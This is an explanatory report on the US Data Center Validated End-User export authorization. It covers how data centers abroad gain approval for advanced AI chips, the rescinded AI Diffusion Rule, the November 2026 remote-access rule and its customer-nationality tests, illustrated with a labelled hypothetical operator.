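# Data Center Validated End-User Authorizations: US Chip Access Conditions and Rules on AI Training

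## Export licences, approved end users and the programme's legal history

The Data Center Validated End-User authorization (Data Center VEU) is a standing permission under United States export law. It lets suppliers ship advanced AI chips to a named company at named data centers abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules for goods with both civil and military uses, created it on 2 October 2024. In return, a company that holds the authorization, called an approved operator, must secure the site, screen its customers, report to BIS and prevent diversion, the movement of chips to a place, user or use that the authorization does not allow.

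In January 2025 BIS rewrote the programme and added limits on the training of advanced AI models. It never enforced the rewrite, and in November 2026 it rescinded the rule that contained it. The episode raises the question of whether duties of this kind could be used to impose a rule on large training runs by any developer, whatever its nationality, or only to control who the customers are. The answer depends largely on what an export licence attaches to.

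### What needs a licence

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when a distributor in Singapore sends servers to Malaysia. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. It can occur without the chips moving, if their owner sells them to another company in that country or uses them for a different purpose.

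The EAR also cover many chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with US technology can remain subject to US law wherever its buyer sends it.

Each controlled item has a classification number. 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain them. The suffix ".z" marks products in other categories that have the same computing capability. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The October 2023 rules set the threshold for the top tier, 3A090.a, at 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance per unit of area. The TPP of a whole data center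 is the sum of the TPP of its chips.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can belong to more than one group. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. Below, "restricted country" means Macau or any D:5 country, and "restricted company" means a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a restricted country.

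A licence requirement allows exports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, which can range from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement.

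BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A supplier needed a licence to ship a chip to China, but under that view a data center in a third country could rent the same chip to a Chinese company without one. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026. It also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals that another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). While the gap was open, the government could regulate renters indirectly, through conditions on the company that received the chips.

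### Who uses the chips, and what they do with them

Export law distinguishes the end user, the party that receives and uses the goods, from the end use, the purpose they serve. A hospital and a missile laboratory that buy the same type of server are different end users. A university that runs both weather models and warhead simulations on one server is a single end user with two end uses. Part 744 of the EAR contains both end-user and end-use controls.

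An approved operator's duties divide in the same way. Some are customer conditions, which depend on who the user is. For example, the operator may not rent more than a set amount of computing power to a firm whose parent company is in Shanghai. Others are activity conditions, which depend on what someone does with the chips. For example, the operator must notify BIS before a customer from any country starts a training run above 10^26 operations.

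A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For large language models, engineers commonly estimate that total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

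The same quantity also equals the number of chips times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in use, times the duration. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of the chips described above perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and pass 10^26 after about 290 days on the same job. TPP measures a rate, not the total operations in a training run, so an exporter's paperwork can establish how fast a data center is, but not whether its owner will use the machines for a year on one model or split them among a thousand small customers.

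Actual rules often combine the two triggers. The October 2023 controls required licences worldwide for specified end uses, but only if someone carried out those uses on behalf of a restricted company. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a computing-power threshold, but it too applies only if the customer is a restricted company. Such a threshold does not turn the rule into an activity condition, because a French or American developer could run the same job without triggering it.

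Export law also places conditions on what users do with controlled goods. The 2024 text of the Data Center VEU forbade using the chips for any activity described in part 744, which includes work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That prohibition concerns the purpose of the work. A condition on the size of a training run would apply to a chatbot as much as to a weapons programme, and there is much less precedent for it in export law.

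### The older programme for China and India

BIS set up the validated end-user programme in 2007 and later extended it to data centers. The original programme was meant to spare trusted foreign companies and their suppliers repeated licence applications. The government vets the recipient once. If the recipient passes, the government adds it to a public list, along with the goods it may receive and the sites that may receive them. Suppliers can then ship those goods to those sites without individual licences.

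A committee of the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides which companies to admit or remove. The *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, require a unanimous vote to admit a company, so a single department can block an applicant, but only a majority to remove one. Refusal creates no new licence requirement, and suppliers can still apply for ordinary licences to ship to the company.

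The recipient may use the goods only at its own facility or one it effectively controls, may consume them during use, and may pass them on only as BIS authorizes. Recipients in China may use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military purposes, though the prohibitions in part 744 apply in both countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revise, suspend or revoke validated end-user status. A rule of 2 December 2024 removed three companies from the programme, as Friedman and O'Casey (2024) reported in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) then removed Intel's former plant in Dalian and the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix. BIS published that rule on 2 September 2025 and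 it took effect on 31 December, which left the companies four months to arrange licences. The possibility of removal gives BIS leverage, because a company that has built its supply chain around licence-free deliveries has a strong reason to keep its status.

When BIS added data centers in 2024, it renamed the old programme "General VEU" and put both into section 748.15 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a copy of that section as it stood after the October 2024 rule, contains these differences:

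| | General VEU | Data Center VEU (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China and India | Any destination where advanced chips need a licence, except D:5 countries |
| Place of use | The company's own facility, or one it effectively controls | The company's own facility in an authorized destination |
| Transfers within a country | Allowed to validated end users | Allowed only between authorized sites of the same operator |
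| Regular reports | Yearly, from reexporters | Twice a year, from reexporters and from the operator itself |
| Content of the operator's reports | None required | Chip inventory, dates of receipt, use of computing power, list of customers and what each does |

The last row matters most for a training rule. A factory that receives machine tools under the General VEU is the end user in the ordinary sense, but a cloud company that receives chips may do little computing of its own, and its customers decide what the chips do. BIS therefore required the operator to account for those customers.

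### From the 2022 chip controls to the 2026 rescission

The programme grew out of the controls that BIS placed on advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022, chiefly to slow China's military use of AI. BIS widened the controls a year later, and from 17 November 2023 advanced chips needed a licence for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for restricted companies anywhere. The expansion brought in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where companies were planning large data centers and the main American worry was diversion.

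BIS created the Data Center VEU in response. Its Federal Register notice (2024) reasoned that some of these destinations could offer "highly trusted environments" for the chips, and that approving a data center once would make exports to it quick and reliable. The sample conditions in the notice focus heavily on customers. They include barring people who work for entities or countries of concern and withholding computing power above set thresholds from such entities and countries. Others cover security and inspections, and none limits training runs in general.

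BIS replaced much of this framework within four months. It released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and published it two days later. As Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains, the rule extended the licence requirement for top-tier chips to the whole world and put a new control on the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models. It also split the Data Center VEU into a Universal VEU (UVEU), which would cover a company across many countries, and a National VEU (NVEU), which would cover it in one. The new terms for operators included the limits on training advanced models.

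Companies were to comply with most of the rule's requirements from 15 May 2025, and validated end users with its baseline security requirements from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it.

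The press release did not amend the regulation, so the rule remained in place for eighteen months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reported. The *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as CustomsMobile reprints them, were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, including vetting requirements for UVEU and NVEU holders that BIS did not intend to enforce.

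Companies also had to work out which older rules still applied. BIS answered part of that question in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The 2023 licence requirement for restricted companies remained in full force wherever they operated, according to the summary of the guidance in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance mattered because, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS had still not formally rescinded the 2025 rule.

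The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (91 FR 74970). The rule mainly restricts data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies, but it also ends the worldwide licence requirement. It keeps the older country-based requirements and adds five destinations where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier meets reporting duties. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

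### What the rescission did to section 748.15

The Data Center VEU predates the AI Diffusion Rule, which rewrote it in January 2025. When BIS rescinded the rule, it may have restored the October 2024 text, or it may have removed data center authorizations altogether and left only the General VEU.

The official summary of the November 2026 rule leaves unclear whether section 748.15 was restored to its earlier text. BIS lists part 748, which contains that section, among the ten parts it amended, and describes the change as rescinding the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. Read literally, that favours restoration, since a separate and earlier rule created the Data Center VEU. But according to Morrison Foerster's alert, BIS removed "most of" the 2025 rule and kept one of its licence exceptions, so the word "rescission" alone cannot establish what any given section now contains.

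The claim that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15 rests on an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Elsewhere, the same article describes only the end of the programme's caps, a much smaller change that restoring the 2024 text would also bring about. Gayed also treats the authorization as part of the January 2025 rule, although BIS had created it three months earlier. The newsletter therefore justifies little more than checking whether BIS removed the framework.

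The available copies of the regulation do not confirm the present legal status of the Data Center VEU either. The copy of section 748.15 on the BIS website is labelled "current regulation", but it was last updated on 1 November 2024, before both the rewrite and the rescission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, a fuller copy of part 748, is current only to 17 May 2026. The amending instructions for part 748 in the November rule, or an edition of the Code later than 19 November 2026, would settle the question, and an operator should check one of them before relying on the authorization.

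If BIS did restore the 2024 text, the programme now covers a different set of countries. That text opens the Data Center VEU to any destination outside D:5 where advanced chips need a licence, so the five newly listed countries would qualify automatically. The authorization would be unnecessary in countries where the licence requirement has ended. Under paragraph (h), the conditions attached to particular chips stop applying to an operator once those chips no longer need a licence for the data center's location. This makes the conditions an awkward basis for a general rule on AI training.

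## How a data center gained approval under the 2024 rule

Sahra Compute, a company invented for this example, is headquartered in Abu Dhabi and rents computing power to other businesses. In October 2024 it wanted 20,000 advanced chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, for a new data center outside the city. It expected three large customers: an Emirati hospital group, an American software company and a French developer that trains its own AI models. Sahra's suppliers could apply for individual licences, or Sahra could seek Data Center VEU authorization.

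### Eligible countries and goods

The United Arab Emirates qualified because exporting advanced chips there required a licence and the country was not in group D:5. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024) also lists Egypt, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam as eligible. A data center in Germany did not need the programme, because most US allies were exempt from the licence requirement. Iraq and Lebanon were ineligible because both were in D:5.

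In the 2024 rule, BIS excluded D:5 countries but, unlike in its other chip rules, did not name Macau. Macau was therefore eligible under a literal reading, though the reviewing departments seem very unlikely to have approved a site there. BIS excluded Macau by name in the January 2025 version.

The authorization could cover more than chips. Sahra could ask for any item on the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology, that needed a licence for the UAE and was necessary for a data center. BIS excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons and "600 series" military items.

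Sahra had to use the items at its own facility. Effective control of someone else's facility was not enough, so it is unclear whether the rule allowed the common arrangement in which a cloud company puts its servers in a building that someone else owns. Each authorization covered a single country. If Sahra later built a site near Riyadh, it would need a separate approval for Saudi Arabia and specific permission to move chips there from Abu Dhabi.

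### What the application had to contain

An applicant sent BIS a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure companies also use to ask how the export rules apply to them. Sahra or one of its suppliers could file the request. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the government could also nominate a company, but the company could decline.

Applications for factories and data centers began with the same questions, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. Sahra had to give its trading names and addresses, its ownership, its subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business with governments or armed forces. It had to list each item it wanted, with its classification, performance and intended use, and explain how it would keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement that it would obey the programme's rules and admit US inspectors.

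BIS then asked data centers ten further questions. Sahra had to justify its need for the controlled items and disclose any dealings with organizations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special US licence requirements. It also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. A cloud company's customer list is commercially sensitive, and Sahra had to submit it before knowing whether it would be approved.

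Under the Federal Register text, Sahra had to submit a technology control plan stating how much computing power each end use needed, including training. The plan might have listed 2,000 chips for the hospital group's imaging software, 6,000 for the American company's services and 12,000 for the French developer's training runs.

That estimate still mattered after approval because BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* treated the information in an application as a continuing representation and required the operator to report any material change promptly. If the French developer later took over all 20,000 chips to train one model, Sahra would arguably have had to tell BIS at once. This reporting duty is the closest the 2024 regulation comes to an activity condition on training, and it applies regardless of the developer's nationality.

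The duty to report material changes would still be a weak rule on AI training. BIS did not define a material change, and any change would be measured against a plan the operator had written. A company that assigned all its chips to training from the start might never have a change to report. The duty also gave BIS information but no power to approve a training run before it began.

### Security duties

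BIS asked for a detailed account of the applicant's security:

| Area | What the applicant had to describe |
|---|---|
| Buildings and networks | Physical and network protection at each site, such as round-the-clock or third-party monitoring |
| Employees | Rules on who may enter the data center or log in to its systems, and a personnel security plan |
| Cloud customers | The standard configuration of the service, and how the operator manages customers' identities and access |
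| Cybersecurity | A cybersecurity plan, and a plan for logging and monitoring |
| Incidents | How the operator identifies, investigates and reports them |
| Network design | The architecture of the network and the companies that provide services to it |
| Supply chain | How the operator keeps out Chinese equipment and vendors |
| Export compliance | Staff instruction and internal procedures |

The regulation set no minimum for most of these areas. For example, it required a personnel security plan but did not specify which background checks to include or how often to repeat them. Sahra proposed its own measures, and the reviewing departments judged whether they were adequate. This let BIS require more of a risky site than of a safe one, but applicants could not tell in advance what would be enough.

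In the preamble, the explanatory text that precedes a regulation, BIS said that the cybersecurity plan should cover compliance with "relevant NIST standards". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency whose security standards many companies follow. BIS did not say which standards were relevant, and the regulation itself calls only for a "cybersecurity plan". Reviewers would therefore look for compliance with NIST standards, but operators had to comply only if BIS wrote this into their approval. BIS set out stricter security standards in January 2025.

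The regulation's supply chain provisions went further than its preamble. The preamble refers to "prohibited" technology and vendors, which suggests companies that the United States had already restricted. The regulation calls for a plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center environment and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Read literally, that would rule out a power supply or cable made in China as well as a Chinese network switch. Few data centers could meet that standard, so approval would have depended heavily on how reviewers interpreted it.

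### Review by four departments and the host government

The application went to the End-User Review Committee, an interagency body that Commerce chairs and that also runs the older programme. The committee had 30 calendar days to decide once every member agency had the complete application, but time spent waiting for more information from the applicant did not count. Because the application had so many open-ended questions, a review could easily have taken months.

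A single department could block Sahra, but an agency that disagreed with the committee's decision could appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. This more senior interagency panel also hears disputes over ordinary licences.

Besides security, the committee considered whether Sahra had obeyed US export law and whether it could guard against diversion and the misuse of computing power. It also considered Sahra's relationships with US and foreign companies and its technology roadmap, and could ask for a site visit before deciding. The committee took into account the UAE's own export controls and its support for the international agreements under which governments coordinate such controls.

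BIS was inconsistent about whether the host government had to give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. In the preamble, BIS wrote that its review would include whether the host country had given these assurances, and that the applicant's government "will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to provide them. But in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), the press release announcing the programme, BIS wrote that the process "may" include them. The regulation does not mention them. King & Spalding advised clients that the host country must provide them, which was the safer reading for a company planning a large investment.

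If assurances were necessary, Sahra's approval depended on negotiations that it did not control and that had no deadline. Assurances had a practical purpose, because US officials cannot inspect a building in Abu Dhabi if the Emirati government objects, whatever the owner has signed.

### The approval letter and the first shipment

If the committee approved Sahra, BIS would send it a letter that named the permitted items and set out the conditions. BIS planned to tailor these conditions to the risks of each case.

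The regulation does not appear to limit BIS to the sample conditions in its notice. BIS could have required Sahra to give notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, or to seek permission for one, without first changing the regulation. But the condition would have applied only to Sahra. A competitor in Doha might have received different conditions, and a developer in a country where chips needed no licence would have had no conditions to meet.

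BIS would then add Sahra to the public list of approved companies, Supplement No. 7 to part 748. The letter itself did not have to be public. The list entries for some chip factories in China show limits on particular equipment, but the regulation did not require BIS to publish conditions on customers, security or computing power.

Before the first shipment, each supplier had to get a certification from Sahra. In it, Sahra acknowledged that it would use the items only for authorized purposes, that it could not divert them, and that US officials could inspect the site. The supplier kept the certification in its export records.

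Suppliers also had to notify Sahra in writing of each item they were sending under the authorization and its classification. The two sides agreed on the timing beforehand, and one notice could cover several shipments. Sahra could use the notices to identify which of its machines came with conditions, which could otherwise be hard to track in a data center that bought equipment from many sources and under several kinds of permission.

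### Half-yearly reports and inspections

Sahra's report to BIS for January to June was due on 15 July, and its report for July to December was due on 15 January. Each report had to give, "as appropriate", the current inventory of items received under the authorization, the date each item arrived and who received it, a description of how the computing power was being used, and a list of current customers with a description of what each customer used.

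BIS could check the inventory against reports from companies that shipped to Sahra from a third country. Every six months, these companies had to report the quantity, value and classification of what they had sent. If a distributor in Singapore reported sending 5,000 chips and Sahra reported receiving 4,600, BIS would know to ask about the other 400.

There was no comparable check on how the chips were used. The regulation did not require Sahra to measure use in any particular unit or to separate training from other work, so an entry such as "AI development, 12,000 chips" might have satisfied it. The reference to current customers is also ambiguous, because a developer that rented the data center in February and left in May might not count as a current customer when Sahra wrote its report in July.

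The reports could also arrive too late to affect a training run. Suppose the French developer started a run on all 20,000 chips on 10 January. At 40% of peak speed, the run would complete about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days and finish on 10 April. Sahra's report for that period was not due until 15 July, more than three months later. The reports also might not reveal a training run at all.

Inspections could fill some of the gaps. BIS planned to review operators' records periodically, and Sahra had to open its records on request, including at the data center. The preamble also describes on-site reviews to check that an operator was meeting its conditions. An inspector could count servers and compare the total with the inventory, or ask for records supporting the description of a customer's use. But the regulation set no schedule for visits and did not require Sahra to keep detailed logs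 of the jobs customers ran.

### Suspension and revocation

BIS could suspend or revoke Sahra's status in whole or in part, and the regulation did not require a notice period. BIS chose to give the chip makers four months' notice in 2025.

Revocation would have ended licence-free deliveries, but section 748.15 did not require an operator to return its chips or turn them off. Sahra would have kept its data center, and the French developer would have kept its model. The threat of revocation was therefore strongest while Sahra was waiting for a large delivery. It would have weakened once the data center was full, then grown again as the chips aged and Sahra wanted newer ones. Penalties for breaking export law were a separate risk that did not depend on future deliveries.

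### How many data centers used the programme

BIS expected the rule to produce ten applications, according to the paperwork estimate that agencies must publish with a new rule. BIS did not separately estimate how long a data center application would take, and used an existing average of 29.4 minutes per submission for a much larger group of export forms. That average is implausibly short for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan, a customer list and a description of the network.

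BIS is not publicly known to have approved any data center under the programme. An approval could hardly have stayed secret, because suppliers could use the authorization only for companies listed in Supplement No. 7. BIS said in its press release that it would identify each approved data center there by name and location, and a Federal Register (2025) notice still described the supplement as the list of approved companies and their facilities. The version BIS published with the October 2024 rule labels established members of the older programme, such as AMD, Samsung and SK hynix in China and GE in India, as "General". Ruling out a data center entry completely would require checking every later amendment.

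Timing probably explains much of this. BIS rewrote the 2024 text in less than four months and never enforced the rewrite. BIS had already said in the September 2024 press release it was working on further regulation and guidance for the programme, which gave companies a reason to wait. An operator that applied immediately would have had to prepare a long application, and perhaps bring its government into talks with Washington, for an authorization whose terms were about to change.

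So the duties described above remain largely untested. It is not known how strictly the committee would have read the ban on Chinese equipment, what description of computing use BIS would have accepted, or whether it would have put a training condition in a letter.

### Individual licences in the Gulf

The large Gulf projects went ahead under individual licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft planned to ship as Nvidia's much faster GB300s. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the Saudi state-backed AI company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

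These figures are in different units. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a GB300 processor about 2,500 trillion, or eight times as many. On that basis the licences compare as follows. The last column assumes that one training run uses all the chips at 40% of their peak speed:

| Recipient | Licensed quantity | In A100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
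|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE, earlier licences | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 21,500 | About 14 months |
| Microsoft, UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 60,400 | About 5 months |
| G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | About 280,000 | About 33 days |
| Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | About 280,000 | About 33 days |

These times are rough estimates, and they are minimums for a company that spreads its chips over several sites or rents many of them to other customers. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, the capacity of G42 and Humain is double the estimate here. Later approvals may also have raised the totals. Despite these uncertainties, G42 and Humain could each buy enough chips to complete a training run above 10^26 operations in about a month.

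The published conditions are brief. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish them. Microsoft described its own safeguards in similarly general terms. The most specific account is an Axios report from December 2024, which said that a Biden-era licence required Microsoft to keep people from arms-embargoed countries, and people on the Entity List, out of a facility in the UAE. This requirement resembles one of the sample conditions for the Data Center VEU, and restricts people based on who they are rather than what they do with the chips.

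None of these published conditions concerns training. The licences may contain unpublished conditions on it, since US law generally keeps licence applications and terms confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The public does not know how often G42 and Humain must report, what they must disclose about customers, or whether they must tell BIS about a large training run. The Data Center VEU would have been only slightly more open. The names and addresses of approved operators and the reporting duties in the regulation would have been public, but the letters setting out each operator's individual conditions could have stayed private.

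Each licence also limits quantity, so G42 must return to BIS when it wants more than its 35,000 GB300 equivalents, and BIS can then review the company's conduct and change the terms. The 2024 regulation set no general limit on the number of chips an approved operator could receive, though BIS could have put one in a letter. Separate licences may therefore have been more attractive to a government that wanted to keep bargaining with its Gulf partners.

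Morrison Foerster explains that the older licence requirements BIS restored still cover the UAE and Saudi Arabia after the rule of November 2026. The new exemption for US-headquartered companies does not extend to either country. Microsoft can therefore receive advanced chips in Malaysia without a licence if its suppliers file the necessary reports (monthly, according to Gayed), but it still needs permission to receive them at its data centers in the UAE.

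## Screening customers, preventing diversion and limiting rented computing power

With 20,000 chips running at Sahra's site outside Abu Dhabi, US officials would have to guard against three problems. Someone could take chips out of the building and sell them in China. Sahra could keep every chip in place but rent some to a company that the United States doesn't want using them. Or an acceptable customer, such as the American software company, could rent chips from Sahra and let somebody else use its account.

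The 2024 terms covered these problems unevenly:

| Problem | What the 2024 terms required | How BIS could find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leave the approved site | Use only at the operator's own facility, transfers only between its authorized sites, and a signed promise not to divert | Compare the operator's inventory with its suppliers' reports, or count the servers |
| A forbidden customer uses chips that stay on site | Sample conditions that limited computing power for entities and countries of concern and kept out people who work for them | Read the customer lists in the application and the half-yearly reports |
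| A permitted customer passes its access on | An account, in the application, of how the operator manages customers' identities and access | Inspect the operator's records, if they show who logs in |

BIS can count chips because they are physical objects. Identifying a forbidden customer is harder, since the operator has to work out who owns a company from registration papers and the customer's own answers. Resold access is even harder to detect, because Sahra would see only its American customer's account, while the person using it might work for a firm Sahra had never heard of. BIS could have banned resale in Sahra's approval letter, but the published terms did not specify how far down the chain of customers an operator had to look.

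The 2024 sample conditions also left unclear whether selling access to a finished model counts as passing on access to computing power. Suppose the French developer trains a chatbot at Sahra's site and sells subscriptions in Shanghai. Its subscribers use Sahra's chips whenever they ask a question, but they cannot run their own programs on them.

### Five meanings of nationality

An operator has to know which customers count as Chinese to apply any of these conditions. The chip rules use at least five tests, which can give different results for the same customer. The table shows their results for a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company and for a Chinese citizen who works in France for a French laboratory.

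| Test | Where it appears | Singapore subsidiary | Chinese citizen at the French laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | January 2026 rule on chip sales to China | Passes | Passes while working in France |
| Headquarters | 2023 licence requirement, November 2026 rule | Passes if it really runs its business from Singapore | Passes |
| Ultimate parent | 2023 licence requirement, November 2026 rule | Fails | Passes |
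| Employer | 2024 sample conditions | Its staff probably fail | Passes |
| Citizenship or origin | Reported condition on Microsoft's site in the UAE | Its Chinese staff fail | Fails |

The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. This test matters most in practice, because a company can easily set up a subsidiary in Singapore but can't easily change who owns the whole group. Most later rules combine it with the headquarters test, and a customer must pass both.

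The result of the employer test depends on its wording. In 2024 BIS referred to people who work for entities of concern. A reviewer would probably count a Chinese company's subsidiary as one, though an approval letter could have set a different test. The condition Axios reported for Microsoft appears to have depended on where people came from. It would have barred the Chinese researcher from the building, even on her French employer's business.

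If she takes a job at the Singapore subsidiary, she becomes a user on behalf of a restricted company, even though her passport and skills have not changed. If she keeps her French job but works from Beijing for a year, she may fail the location test, depending on whether BIS regards her or the laboratory as the user. The headquarters and parent tests therefore apply to corporate groups rather than individuals. Under these tests, a French laboratory does not have to sort its staff by passport. The risk that an employee passes results to a foreign government is left to the security conditions.

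Citizenship does matter under the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreign person controlled technology or source code as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. A chip's design files are controlled technology, but ordinary use of the chip over a network does not give the user its design.

### Why renting fell outside the controls

The EAR regulate items, meaning goods, software and technology. When a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Malaysia, it sends data and instructions to the server and receives results. The server stays in Malaysia, and the company gets neither the chip nor its design. BIS used similar reasoning in its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing.

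It treated software similarly, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could host a program on a US server and let foreigners use it without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions mattered little while the controls on computers were narrow. After the 2023 expansion, the Singapore subsidiary in the example could rent chips under them that no supplier could ship to it without a licence. The sample conditions for the Data Center VEU would have narrowed that gap, but only at sites whose operators accepted them in exchange for easier deliveries. They would not have applied to data centers that needed no licence or had already bought their chips.

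The government cited this gap as its reason for acting in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule's aim as bringing protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments.

### How the remote-access rule works

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a restricted company. Because this requirement attaches to the chips and so restricts remote access only indirectly, Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. News reports often describe the rule as treating remote access itself as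 an export. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a research firm's article, is one example.

The duty attaches to chips, so the rule can apply only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally, but chips that never leave the United States are outside the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

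A "significant" volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold in H100s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or about 95 of the eight-chip servers in which companies usually buy them. Far fewer of the newest chips are needed: about 300 GB300 processors at most, on the speed used above for the Gulf licences. At Sahra's site, where each chip has a TPP of 16,000, the threshold equals 750 chips, under 4% of the total. An operator does not have to hand a restricted company most of its data center to need a licence.

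Because TPP is a rate, a restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for two years does not, even though the second company could do far more computing in total.

Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up capacity across "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Sahra rented 400 chips in Abu Dhabi and 400 in Riyadh to one Chinese company, and ran the two sites as one system, the total would be 12.8 million TPP and Sahra's suppliers would need a licence. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve restricted companies separate from the rest.

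It is less certain whether BIS would count several small restricted customers together or separately. Wiley Rein describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". Ten Chinese firms with 80 of Sahra's chips each would put the data center over the limit if BIS counts them together, and the operator could then need a licence. If BIS counts them separately, none would come close to the limit, and the operator might not have to do anything.

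#### What a supplier must know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. If a Brazilian data center has announced a large Chinese tenant, a server maker that ships to it cannot claim ignorance just because the order didn't mention the tenant.

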